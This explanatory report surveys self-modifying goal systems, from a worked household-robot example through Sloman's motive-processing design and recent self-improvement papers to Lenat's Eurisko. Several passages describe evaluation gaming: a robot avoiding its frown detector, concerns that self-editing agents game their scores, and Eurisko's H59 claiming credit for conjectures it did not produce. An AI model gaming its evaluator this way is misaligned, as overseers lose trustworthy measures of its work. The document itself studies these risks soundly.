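# Robots that change their own goals, the mechanisms behind those goals, and the rules for changing them

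## Goals, the mechanisms behind them and the rules that change them

Most robots pursue goals that people have set for them. Learning usually makes a robot better at reaching those goals without changing them. In some designs, experience can also add or remove goals, and it can change the mechanisms that produce goals and settle conflicts between them. In a few, it can even change the rules that govern these changes. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1978) described an early design of this kind, for a robot that makes and compares its own motives. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on a language model and edits its own code, including the code that does the editing.

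Much of the recent work is called "recursive self-improvement", which means improving the process that produces improvements, then using the improved process to produce the next improvement. Despite the name, a robot can also change its goals, or its way of changing them, for the worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows in a formal setting that a guarantee about one change need not hold for a long series of changes.

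### A robot that tidies and recharges

Suppose a household robot has two standing goals, to keep the living room tidy and to keep its battery above 20% charge. It can tidy with a vacuum, which is fast and loud, or by picking things up with its arm, which is slow and quiet. It currently ranks speed above quiet, so it vacuums every evening. It can detect the owner's frown with its camera, and its software treats a frown as a sign that what it just did was unwelcome.

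Suppose the owner asks the robot to tidy the shed. The robot now has a new goal. A goal is a specification of something to achieve, maintain or avoid, and it must be able to steer action. Nothing else about the robot has changed, and the goal can lapse once the shed is tidy.

Suppose instead that the robot acquires a routine that detects clutter anywhere and sets a goal of clearing it. The routine is a goal generator, a mechanism that produces new goals. This is a much larger change than it looks, because one generator gives the robot an open-ended supply of goals. The robot will set out to clear the shed this week, the garage next week and at some point the neighbour's porch, even though nobody asked it to clear the porch.

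The robot might also come to rank avoiding noise above finishing soon. Both are goals as defined above, and the mechanism that ranks goals or settles conflicts between them is called a goal comparator. Changing the comparator can alter the robot's behaviour considerably even if its list of goals stays the same.

Finally, the owner's frown might come to have a greater effect on the robot's later learning. That is a change to the change rule, the procedure that alters goals, generators, comparators or other parts of the system in response to experience. The robot acts as it did before until the next frown, so a test of what it does before then would miss the change.

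Sloman calls a goal a "motive", so *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) uses the terms "motive generators" and "motive comparators". All these mechanisms are part of control and learning. Changes to a robot's body, such as fitting itself with a longer arm, would raise other questions and are not covered here. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve through experience, also leaves out the automatic design of robot bodies.

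### Policy, reward, utility function, evaluator

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A robot's policy turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into the next motor command. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, for example 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else.

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher meaning preferred. Designers often build one out of rewards. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful, takes as his typical case the expected sum of all rewards from the present time $t$ to the end of the machine's life $T$:

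$$u = E[\,r(t) + r(t+1) + \dots + r(T)\,]$$

A system can have goals without having a utility function. The household robot could settle every conflict with a short list of priorities, without assigning a number to any outcome.

An evaluator is the component that judges whether an outcome or a proposed change is good. In the household robot, the evaluator is the frown detector. Luo and colleagues point out that on a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned detector has to supply the rewards, and a check can miss whatever it does not sense. It can also report something that is not there, so the frown detector may register an owner squinting into the sun as displeased.

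### Two evenings, worked by hand

Write $G_t$ for the robot's goals at time $t$, $M_t$ for the mechanisms that produce and compare them, $U$ for the change rule and $e_t$ for what the robot experiences between $t$ and $t+1$. If the change rule is fixed, experience alters only the goals and the mechanisms:

$$(G_{t+1}, M_{t+1}) = U(G_t, M_t, e_t)$$

A self-applying change rule can also alter itself, so each step yields the next rule as well:

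$$(G_{t+1}, M_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(G_t, M_t, U_t, e_t)$$

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a similar scheme for software agents. A pair represents the agent's model parameters and the scaffolding around them, and an operator, also called U, updates the pair.

Suppose the household robot's comparator now has two weights, 9 for speed and 4 for quiet, and the larger one decides how the robot tidies. When someone makes a request, the robot's fixed change rule adds the thing requested to its goals, and when someone frowns, the rule adds 2 to the weight on quiet.

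On the first evening, the owner asks the robot to tidy the shed and frowns at the vacuum. $G_1$ is $G_0$ plus "tidy the shed", and the weight on quiet in $M_1$ is 6. On the second evening, the owner frowns again. $G_2$ is the same as $G_1$, but the weight on quiet in $M_2$ is 8. Speed still has a higher weight, so the robot will use the vacuum a third time. $U$ has not changed since the robot left the factory, and anyone who has read its two lines can predict that one more frown will raise the weight on quiet to 10 and make the robot put the vacuum away.

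For the self-applying version, replace the 2 with a number $k$ that starts at 2, and add two lines about the rule itself:

1. On a request, add the thing requested to the goals.
2. On a frown, add $k$ to the weight on quiet.
3. Then double $k$.
4. If quiet now outweighs speed, delete lines 3 and 4.

The same two evenings go differently. After the first, the goals include the shed, quiet is 6 and $k$ is 4. Line 4 has no effect because 6 is less than 9, so $U_1$ has the same four lines as $U_0$ but a larger $k$. After the second frown, quiet rises by 4 to 10, $k$ becomes 8, and line 4 removes line 3 and itself.

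| | Quiet, fixed rule | Quiet, self-applying rule | $k$ | Lines in the self-applying rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| After the first frown | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| After the second frown | 8 | 10 | 8 | 1 and 2 |

After one evening the two versions have the same goals and weights, and would tidy in the same way. They differ only in how they will respond to the next frown. After two evenings the self-applying rule has become fixed, because neither of the remaining lines can alter it, and it is a rather bad rule. If the owner now frowns because the quiet tidying lasts until midnight, line 2 will raise the weight on quiet to 18, and no remaining line can correct this. Nobody chose that result, although anyone with the four lines and a record of the evenings could have computed it.

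### A stack with a top, and a rule that can alter itself

A more cautious way to let a change rule change is to keep the rule that adjusts the comparator and add a second rule that only adjusts the first, for instance by doubling $k$ whenever there are five frowns in a week. Nothing adjusts the second rule. The designer could add a third rule to adjust it, and so on, but the stack would still be finite, so its top rule would be fixed.

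Zhang and colleagues object to this kind of design. In many self-improving systems, a "meta agent" modifies the agent that does the work, and the meta agent's own fixed design limits what the system can become. Adding a meta-meta agent moves the limit up one level, which leads to an infinite regress. They instead put the working agent and the meta agent into one editable program, so that the part that makes modifications can modify itself. Schmidhuber removes the levels differently. His machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof that it raises utility, and because the proof must account for the effect on every later rewrite, all the levels collapse into one.

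In the household rule, the two arrangements differ by one line. With line 3 but not line 4, the robot has a stack of two, because line 3 changes $k$ and nothing changes line 3. Line 4 makes the rule self-applying because line 4 can delete itself. In *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026), a recent example with language models, an agent follows a written procedure for improving other written procedures, and the procedure it follows can also be the one it is improving. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) uses the same five agents in a fast loop that rewrites the procedure for the task and a slower loop that rewrites the instructions guiding those rewrites.

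*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that the distinction between rules and what they change holds at every level. In a conventional neural network, a fixed learning algorithm updates the weights. A self-referential network updates all its own variables, written as $\phi \leftarrow g_\phi(x)$, where the variables $\phi$ determine how the input $x$ changes $\phi$. However, Kirsch and Schmidhuber also prove that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing that network's variables in memory and using its own fixed weights to update them.

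The same trick works on the household robot. Suppose we treat the four lines as data, part of $M$, and use $U$ to name the program that reads the lines and carries them out. Then $U$ never changes, and the robot does exactly what it did before. So behaviour alone cannot show whether a robot has a self-applying change rule, because the answer depends partly on where one draws the line between rule and data. Relabelling does not affect how much of the machinery that steers later learning can be changed by experience. Frowns alter $k$ and can strike out lines in the self-applying version, whereas no frown can ever alter the 2 in the fixed version.

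### What stays fixed, and in what sense

Even a thoroughly self-applying robot runs something it did not choose. To choose a rule, the robot needs a procedure for choosing, and if it chooses that procedure too, it needs another procedure to do so. The first procedure in this chain must therefore run without the robot having chosen it. In the household robot, the chain begins with the four lines from the factory and the program that reads them. The lines can disappear later. The program could perhaps be changed too, but the old program would have to make the change, and the hardware would have to run the new one. Zhang and colleagues accept that every implemented system, including their own, has some fixed boundary, and they give hardware, execution environment and objective as examples. Kirsch and Schmidhuber set out to avoid any fixed, human-designed optimiser, but they still keep a step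 that gives more running time to versions that perform better. They leave open whether that step is itself an optimiser.

The fixed part can be large. In *RSIFlow* (2026), one agent improves both another agent and itself, but the parameters of the improving agent's language model never change. That agent develops only through changes to its harness, the layer of actions, skills and plans around the model.

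"Fixed" also covers two situations. In the first, a designer protects a part on purpose. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model and the number of rounds outside the code that their program can edit. In their main experiments, they also keep the method for picking which version to modify next outside that code. They do this for safety, to keep runs comparable and to reduce the risk that the program games its own evaluation. In the second, a part stays the same because the system cannot reach it. A rewrite of Schmidhuber's machine can replace all of its software, including the proof searcher, but not the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

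The difference matters once a system gains new abilities. A manufacturer might store the robot's charging routine in read-only memory but leave the frown detector unprotected, so that the detector stays the same only because the change rule doesn't mention it. A line added later about camera settings could then change what registers as a frown, even though no one decided to make the detector changeable.

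Locking the detector's code also leaves a gap, because the robot can still affect the detector's input. If the robot learns to vacuum while the owner is out, the detector will register no frowns, even though its code is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They hid the final test tasks from their program, which prevents direct leakage, but they note that this does not rule out gaming of the scores used during training.

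### Four questions for every case

Existing ways of classifying this field overlap. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, arrange 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by how far the loop runs without people. *Dalek* (2026), which proposes an architecture for agents, reduces work on recursive self-improvement to what changes, who evaluates the change and how the system retains the result. For robots that change their own goals, the four most useful questions are what can change, what stays fixed, what judges a change and what anyone has observed.

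The third is harder when the thing that changes is a change rule. An evaluator can judge a new comparator by watching the robot tidy for an evening. A new change rule may make no difference that evening, so the evaluator has to judge what the robot becomes under it. Luo and colleagues describe a test that trains identical learners with equal budgets, one under the old procedure and one under the new, then compares the results using an evaluation that neither procedure can alter. *Skill$^{\infty}$* similarly scores its improving procedure by the average gain of the procedures it has worked on over their starting versions. For the household robot, this would mean giving two identical machines different change rules and the same frowns for a month.

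A design on paper, a proof, a simulation and a hardware trial support very different conclusions, and even a successful trial may show less than its authors hoped. A robot that gets better at tidying has improved its behaviour, but a fixed rule can also produce that improvement. To credit recursion, Luo and colleagues require evidence that what the improving component has learned helps it produce its own next improvement, compared with a control that lacks only that knowledge. According to their review, existing studies provide evidence of better behaviour and better learning procedures, but no study on physical robots has yet isolated a gain due to recursion.

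## Sloman's design for a robot that makes and compares its own motives

Chapter 6 of Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* sketches a program that would act on many motives at once, notice things it was not looking for and drop a plan when something better turned up. The sketch was meant to counter a view many people held in the 1970s, that a computer program blindly follows one simple rule after another. In chapter 10 Sloman adds that such a program could change its goals, then the rules for generating and comparing goals, and that these changes could even extend "recursively, to the mechanisms for change". He admits that a team of experienced programmers could not build the system from his description.

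### The stores and the programs that use them

The motivational store in Sloman's design holds the robot's purposes, preferences, principles and plans, along with descriptions of situations to avoid. The rest of the system can access any goal in the store, whereas some simpler programs of the time kept goals in a stack and could access only the last one added.

A resources catalogue lists what the robot can use, including tools and procedures. The robot can use it to look up a procedure that might achieve a purpose, or to look up a procedure's other effects, which may help or hinder another purpose. A process-purpose index records the motives behind each thing the robot is doing or has put on hold. Monitors are programs that check for particular events inside or outside the robot. The central administrator chooses which motives to act on, and starts and interrupts procedures.

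The household robot might interrupt its search of the hall for the owner's keys to tidy the living room, then find the keys under a cushion. A monitor compares this new fact with the robot's unfulfilled purposes and finds a match. The index shows that the hall search served the purpose of finding the keys, so the administrator cancels the search unless the index also links it to another purpose, such as tracing a draught. Without the index, the robot might resume searching the hall for the keys after it had found them.

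Another set of programs reviews long records of events. If the robot has failed at several tasks, these programs may find a common cause and modify the procedure responsible. To know what to modify, they have to distinguish errors in the robot's procedures from bad luck. Many questions about why the robot failed will have no answer yet, and Sloman suggests adding them to the motivational store as new purposes. For example, a robot that cannot work out why it keeps dropping cups would give itself the goal of finding out. In this report's terms, the review programs are both a change rule and a goal generator.

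### Why the motives should be explicit and some choices automatic

Sloman wants motives stored in explicit form because a system whose motives are only implicit in its decision procedures will find it much harder to become aware of its reasons and to revise how it decides. Suppose two robots both prefer speed to quiet. One has an entry in its motivational store that ranks speed above quiet. The other has no such entry, but its tidying procedure always tries the vacuum first. They behave alike until there is a reason to change. The first robot can then find the entry, see that it led to the frowns and edit it, while the second has no entry to look up.

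Explicit storage slows a robot down. Sloman expects that the robot may need one language for building and debugging a procedure and another for running it, and that the fast version will be harder to understand and modify. He also lists ways a program can lose access to facts about itself. It may keep no record of a step, keep a record that no index points to, or overwrite its working notes before anything reads them. So a preference can be explicit when the robot acquires it and practically inaccessible a year later. Most learned preferences in a neural network resemble the second robot's from the start, because the network spreads them over its weights.

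Sloman concludes that a robot must make at least some choices automatically, without deliberation. Otherwise the regress that keeps a robot from choosing all its own rules would also arise within a single decision, such as the administrator's choice between the shed and the living room. The robot must also act on some motives automatically, because no action would start if each one needed a plan first.

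Sloman's example is a trip to Liverpool. If the purpose "go to Liverpool" matches a procedure in the catalogue, the procedure can start at once. If it matches nothing, the administrator tries "make a plan for going to Liverpool", which may match a general procedure for finding routes. If that fails too, finding a plan becomes a purpose, to be taken up when something relevant appears. Each attempt ends in a match that triggers something automatically, and monitors are meant to catch poor automatic choices.

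The regress argument shows only that the robot must apply some rule without examining it on each occasion. It could be a different rule each time, so a choice that is automatic on one occasion can still be open to revision later. Sloman even allows the central administrator to change in character, and compares the administrator to the political party in power.

### Generators of generators

The revised online edition of the book distinguishes first-order motivators, such as goals and desires, from second-order mechanisms that generate or compare them, such as attitudes and policies. This wording may not date from 1978, because the edition contains some unmarked later changes. However, *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) already uses the term "motive-generators".

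An attitude is a good example of a generator. If the household robot has a protective attitude to the owner's elderly father, it will form the goal of moving a rug before he trips on it, and later of fetching his glasses. No list of goals written in advance would contain these. Sloman later used the term "motive generator generator" for a mechanism that creates generators. The household robot would have one if, whenever it entered a new kind of place, it wrote itself a routine for spotting what counts as clutter there.

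A correction to the robot has to reach at least the level that caused the problem. If the owner cancels the goal of clearing the neighbour's porch, the porch routine will produce it again next week. Deleting that routine leaves in place the mechanism that wrote it, which will write a similar one when the robot first visits the neighbour's greenhouse. A list of the robot's current goals will not show which level caused the problem.

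Comparators are also more complicated than the pair of weights in the household example. Beaudoin and Sloman's design assesses goals for importance, urgency, cost and opportunity. A goal can be urgent because it is lost after a deadline, like catching a train, or because delay gradually reduces its value, like an essay that loses marks for each day it is late. Urgency does not always rise steadily, because a gardener who misses the planting season can wait for the next one. The assessments can be descriptions rather than numbers, and they may leave two goals unranked. For example, a person may judge one goal good for health and another good for friendships but have no common scale for comparing them.

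### A desire copied from something seen

In a 2009 note, Sloman described a very simple machine that copies a process it perceives into a desire and then acts on the desire, without any reward. Neither a person nor an existing goal supplies the new motive. He called this kind of motivation "architecture-based", because it comes from how the machine is built, and contrasted it with "reward-based" motivation.

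For example, the household robot might see a child roll a ball down a plank. Its perceptual system stores a description of the event, and a reflex copies the description into the motivational store, where it specifies something to bring about. The administrator schedules this for a free moment, the catalogue supplies a procedure for pushing small objects, and the robot rolls the ball down the plank. No component predicts a benefit or scores the result. The robot may learn something about slopes that later helps it with a pram, but no expectation of this helped produce the desire.

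A reflex of the same kind could alter the architecture, depending on where it puts the copy. Suppose the robot three times sees its owner pick up a cup from the floor and put it on the table. If the reflex writes "put this cup on the table" into the motivational store, the robot has a new goal. If it adds "whenever there is a cup on the floor, form the goal of putting it on the table" to the robot's routines, the robot has a new generator. Sloman's 1978 design also treats a system's internal parts as part of its environment, since the system can inspect and act on them. The robot could therefore perceive an adjustment to its own comparator and copy it as a desire to make such an adjustment again.

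None of these steps checks whether the copied process is good. The reflex would respond to a dog pulling cushions off the sofa as readily as to the owner and the cup. Other parts of the system would have to reject the new motive afterwards, using their standards at the time. If a reflex could also write to the comparator, it might change those standards before the system applied them.

### Whether a hidden reward does the work

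One reply is that the reward exists but is hidden. Evolution gave young animals a tendency to copy what they see because copying was beneficial, and a designer who installs such a reflex in a robot does so for its benefits. On this view, the robot's behavior serves a reward that someone else computed in advance.

The reply is right about where the reflex came from, but it does not describe what happens in the robot. Even if rolling balls never taught the robot anything useful, the reflex would keep producing the same desires. A robot that learns from reward would gradually stop rolling balls if the reward disappeared and it continued to learn, so an experiment could tell the two designs apart. One could save the reply by inventing a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else, but this would explain nothing because it would fit any behaviour.

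The reply is stronger if someone keeps adjusting the reflex. Suppose a manufacturer runs a thousand robots with slightly different copying reflexes, scores their work each year and gives the best reflex to the next thousand. No single robot computes a reward, but reward still shapes the reflex from one generation of robots to the next. Anyone who claims that a robot's motivation is free of reward should therefore state which period the claim covers and whether the system includes an outer training loop.

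A different objection concerns choice. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that some mechanism must weigh each behaviour against any other that might replace it, and that options compete on expected reward. *Emotion as Motivated Behavior* extends this to emotions, which it treats as behaviours competing in a "common market of motivation". On this view, even if a reflex can create a desire without reward, something must compare that desire with the others on a common measure.

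Sloman agrees that a robot must settle conflicts but denies that it needs a common measure to do so. A robot that must act quickly in a complicated world will need many rules of thumb, including rules for choosing between rules, and these need not maximise any overall utility. In a note added in 2001, he argues that converting everything into a common currency loses information. For example, if the household robot has only weights of 9 for speed and 4 for quiet, it vacuums now. If it also knows that noise is a problem only until the baby wakes at four, it can wait until then and satisfy both motives. A supporter of the common measure could add "vacuum at four" as an option with its own number, but the robot must first come up with that option, and the two weights do not help it do so.

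Beaudoin and Sloman go further and argue that a common scale is impossible for people. If all our goals had values on one scale, our preferences would be transitive: someone who preferred A to B and B to C would have to prefer A to C. They say this is contrary to the facts, but they cite no experiment in support. The rival account has an answer too, because it uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. In a simple version, a reward $A$ due in $D$ days has the present value

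$$V = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

If a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives, the preference between a reward of 6 on day 10 and a reward of 10 on day 11 reverses over time. On day 0 the first is worth 6/11, about 0.55, and the second 10/12, about 0.83, so the later reward wins. On day 10 the first is worth 6 and the second 10/2 = 5, so the earlier one wins. Both rewards are valued on the same scale throughout, so inconsistent choices over time do not rule out a common measure. This does not affect Sloman's weaker claim that a robot can work without one, which is all his design requires.

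### Explaining what a robot can do without predicting what it will do

In Chapter 10, Sloman argues that a design can explain how a system is able to do something without giving any basis for predicting when it will do it, because a description of an ability does not specify the conditions under which the system will use it or rule out interference from other processes. This applies to every robot in this field. It also applies to people. A working model of vision may explain how a person is able to read a faded sign, but whether she reads it today depends on her interests, her hopes and what else is on her mind.

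Errors are no easier to predict. A program that recognises people only by their looks will sometimes mistake a stranger for a friend. A person using the same visual method won't make that mistake if she knows that the friend is abroad.

In a 1981 review of the book, the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised the theory of science behind Sloman's design, which holds that explaining possibilities is a core part of science even when no observation could prove the explanation false. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also criticised the chapter containing this claim. In chapter 10, Sloman had already proposed comparing rival designs by the variety and intricacy of what they produce. This is a real test of whether a design works, since it may fail to produce the behaviour at all when somebody builds it. But a neighbour could not use the test to predict whether the household robot will come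 onto their porch.

An account of the robot's abilities would be useful to that neighbour mainly if it showed that the robot could not do something. A robot that cannot open the gate will stay off the porch whatever its motives. Ruling out behaviour this way requires a list of the robot's abilities that is complete and stays complete. Sloman's robot can construct new procedures and, according to chapter 10, new goals and new ways of comparing them, so the list describes the robot only as it was when the list was written.

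The robot is still predictable in principle. Anyone with the four lines of the self-applying frown rule and a record of the evenings could work out what the rule would become. Sloman's point is that the four lines alone are not enough to predict the result, because it also depends on the frowns. Whether the full program and a full record always make prediction possible is a separate question about formal limits.

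### Motives that are the robot's own

In the section on free will, Sloman grants that a robot needs some desires and strategies from the start, since otherwise it would have no basis for acting, but he says these need not last long. A robot that spends years among people could extend and reject its first program until its designers no longer recognised it. It would then act on its own motives rather than theirs, and Sloman asks what more anyone could want from freedom.

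They might want the robot to have some say in the result. Neither the designer nor the robot chose the final form of the self-applying frown rule. A memory fault could also give a robot motives that no designer intended, but that would not be freedom. Sloman requires more than change, because his robot would construct goals and principles by exploring alternatives and finding which are "most satisfactory to live with". This is the closest he comes to naming an evaluator, but he does not say what measures satisfaction or what happens if the robot changes that measure too. A robot that came to be satisfied by whatever it was already doing would pass his test without exploring any alternatives.

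In the epilogue, Sloman writes that really helpful servants will need desires, and that some will have to revise their motives as they learn, because their circumstances will change. They may then acquire aims their designers did not foresee. He expects people either to suppress the robots or to design limits into their minds to protect human interests, and he thinks the second may be worse. He compares it with the breeding of a servile caste in *Brave New World*. Zhang and colleagues, who keep the evaluator out of their program's reach, treat the same kind of limit as a sensible precaution. The disagreement depends largely on whether the machine can be wronged. Sloman was writing about machines that think and feel, and he doubted that anyone would solve the remaining problems within a hundred years.

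### Interruptions, emotions and the robot nursemaid

A robot with many motives has to let new ones interrupt what it is doing, but it will achieve nothing if every new motive does so. Sloman and Croucher connect this with emotions, which they trace to interactions in which something that fulfils or violates a motive, or sets off a motive generator, disturbs the processes that other motives have produced. In an online post from about 1990, Sloman stressed that the capacity for emotional states is a side effect of the mechanisms an agent needs to cope with limited resources and many changing motives. Actually feeling an emotion would require additional mechanisms for self-monitoring.

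To manage the interruptions, Beaudoin and Sloman proposed giving each new goal a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, which they call its "insistence". A filter with an adjustable threshold blocks goals of low insistence while the robot is busy with something important. The filter has to act before any careful comparison, because careful comparison is one of the things it protects from interruption, so it will sometimes block a goal it should have let through. Changing the comparator may therefore have no effect on a goal that never gets past the filter.

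Their test case is a simulated nursery, an idea that came from Sloman. Robot babies arrive and move between play areas surrounded by ditches. They can fall in, run out of battery, become ill or, if an area gets too crowded, start hitting one another. Simple robot nannies send reports to a nursemaid, a stationary machine outside the nursery. The nursemaid has to look after as many babies as possible but cannot respond to every report. If the infirmary holds more than three babies, they all recover more slowly. The nursemaid may therefore have to choose between an injured baby and one heading for a ditch while an earlier rescue is still in progress.

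Beaudoin was still implementing this model when the proposal appeared in 1991, and the project led to his doctoral thesis. The proposal lists four main requirements: several processes running at once, independent sources of motivation, a filter on attention, and the processing of motives in stages. None of them requires the nursemaid to revise its own generators or comparators, so even a complete implementation would test how a robot handles its motives but would not test the recursive part of the 1978 design.

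Other parts of that design existed in separate programs. Sloman's own vision program, POPEYE, ran several processes side by side to read words in pictures made of dots, but an application for funds to extend it failed around 1978. Gerald Sussman's HACKER was a working example of a program with procedures that construct, test and modify other procedures. Sloman's group at Birmingham later built SimAgent, a free software toolkit for trying out different architectures, including ones that monitor and modify themselves. *robo-CAMAL* (Davis and Gwatkin, 2010) describes a robot controller that combines a multi-level model of motivation with reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions. The machine outlined in a few paragraphs of chapter 10, which would change its goals, its ways of generating and comparing them, and its ways of changing all of these, was never built.

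## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko, a program whose rules could rewrite one another and sometimes themselves. He conceived it in 1976 and was still extending it in 1983. It had no robot body, and its subjects included mathematics, circuit design and a war game. Its rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, which suggest a promising step without guaranteeing that it will work.

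Lenat had learned from an earlier program, AM, that a fixed set of heuristics becomes less useful as a program moves into new areas. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) recounts that AM started with a hundred concepts from set theory and about two hundred heuristics. In a one-hour run, it defined two hundred more concepts, and about half of them, including the prime numbers, were reasonable. But as AM moved away from set theory, its heuristics no longer kept it from useless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and it could not make the new heuristics it needed.

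### Slots, tasks and worth

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that stores everything it works with, including numbers, weapons and heuristics, as records with named slots. A weapon's record has slots for its range and the damage it does, and a heuristic's record has slots for its conditions and actions. Because the format is the same, a heuristic that can edit a weapon's record can also edit a heuristic's record.

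Most records have a "worth" between 0 and 1000. The energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had two. Its worth as a weapon fell from 500 to 100 because, in simulated battles, a ship with enough armour was immune to it. Its worth as a subject for Eurisko to explore fell from 500 to 400 because the program had searched for analogies between it and other weapons and found little. Eurisko also derived a rule from the gun's decline, that a weapon that never hits at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. The rule was sound, but the gun had failed mainly because of armour.

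Each topic has its own agenda of tasks, such as finding out what a newly designed circuit does. Each task has a list of reasons for doing it, which determine its priority. Eurisko takes the top task, checks whether the reasons still hold, and puts the task back if its priority has dropped below that of the next one. Otherwise, it runs the heuristics that seem relevant, which can fill in slots, create new records or add tasks to an agenda. Afterwards it records how much time the task took and the results.

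The tasks are Eurisko's goals, so a heuristic that adds tasks is a goal generator. Priorities and worths serve as a comparator, since they determine which task comes next and help determine which heuristic runs first. Even a user's request becomes a task with a very high but finite priority, so Eurisko can do something else first.

A heuristic that edits heuristics is a change rule, and Lenat saw no need to put such rules in a class of their own. One of them was to look for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just slow. It fitted that description itself, so Eurisko applied it to itself. One of the resulting narrower rules was to try extreme specialisation on things that were usually slow. Eurisko later defined a separate class for rules that work on rules, and kept it because running them on other rules took much longer than running them on ordinary concepts.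 According to Lenat, this is because testing a rule may mean building and testing a dozen concepts.

### How H12 became H12′ and what replaced it

Lenat follows a heuristic labelled H12 through one revision. Each heuristic in Eurisko has a quick test that checks whether it might be relevant and a more careful one that checks whether it is. H12 had run many times, so another heuristic, for generalising anything that had often been used successfully, added the task of generalising H12 to an agenda.

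When the task came up, a further heuristic changed the AND between the conditions of H12's quick test to OR, producing H12′. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the careful test no more often, and the quick test took about as long as before. Lenat does not say what H12 was about, but a household robot could make the same mistake. Suppose its quick test for tidying an object is whether the object is on the floor and small enough to lift. With "or" in place of "and", the robot would also consider every sofa, then reject it in the careful test.

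After deleting H12′, Eurisko wrote several heuristics that would have prevented its creation. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another forbade generalising the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

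H12 itself came out of this unchanged. What changed was how Eurisko would revise other heuristics from then on.

### Two tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results come from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives around $10^{50}$ possible designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers thought best.

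Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle against an earlier version and compared the two. It then wrote several rules that would each have favoured the winner and tested them on past battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. The most general rule it found was to choose a value that is nearly extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, and most were slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

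That fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. In a typical battle against about twenty large ships, Eurisko lost around 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5. After the second exchange it had 70 left to the enemy's 11, and after the fifth the enemy had none. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Between the two national tournaments, according to Lenat and colleagues, it also won a regional one with a fleet it designed in two days, after the organisers had announced a dozen rule changes.

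Lenat and colleagues take this speed as a sign that the heuristics carried over from one set of rules to the next. The heuristics probably did carry over, since the nearly-extreme rule soon led to a ship with huge weapons and no defence, which played a key role in 1982. But nobody ran the 1982 search without the 1981 heuristics, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The program's judgement is also hard to separate from Lenat's. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and after each night's run Lenat deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them.

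Eurisko did not fully recognise the value of one design, a tiny lifeboat that nothing could hit. It was the sole survivor of a fleet that had otherwise been a disaster. Lenat noticed this one morning and made sure that the tournament fleet included such a ship. In the final, he told his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, the lifeboat could hold the front alone while the other ships withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered without a fight. Lenat reports a similar case in an earlier paper, in which Eurisko came up by chance with fighters that needed no carrier but did not recognise their value.

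### Circuits built from tiles

In the circuit work, Eurisko looked for small devices for multilayer chips. In a first experiment it quickly produced well-known transistors and diodes, as expected, because Lenat and colleagues had chosen a descriptive language that could express these devices briefly. They then had it combine cubes of metal, insulator and silicon like tiles. At first it had no heuristics to guide the search, and it found almost nothing in thousands of hours.

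Using about a hundred heuristics, Eurisko produced twelve initial designs, six of which were valuable. All six came from a single heuristic that made a known device more symmetrical. One result was a device that the chip expert James Gibbons, a co-author, had already invented. Another computed two logical functions at once with only seven regions of material, and Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982.

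Published figures give very different estimates of how much the heuristics helped. A blind design took 0.9 seconds and a guided one about 30 seconds. If one blind design in 10,000 was valuable and one guided design in 10, the heuristics cut the wait for a valuable design from two and a half hours to five minutes. But the same paper puts the blind rate below one in a billion, which means a wait of more than 28 years. Lenat's 1983 paper mentions one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates, or about four hours of work if each took 30 seconds. The figures may refer to different versions of the program or different standards of value. The symmetry heuristic used in the circuit work came from Eurisko's general stock, so its success is better evidence for the value of good heuristics than for the value of a program that revises them.

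### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name to that conjecture's list of discoverers.

Suppose a good conjecture adds 10 to the worth of every heuristic on its list, and three heuristics produce two good conjectures each. Each of the three gains 20. H59 produced none of the conjectures, but it adds its name to all six lists and gains 60, so it now ranks above the three that did.

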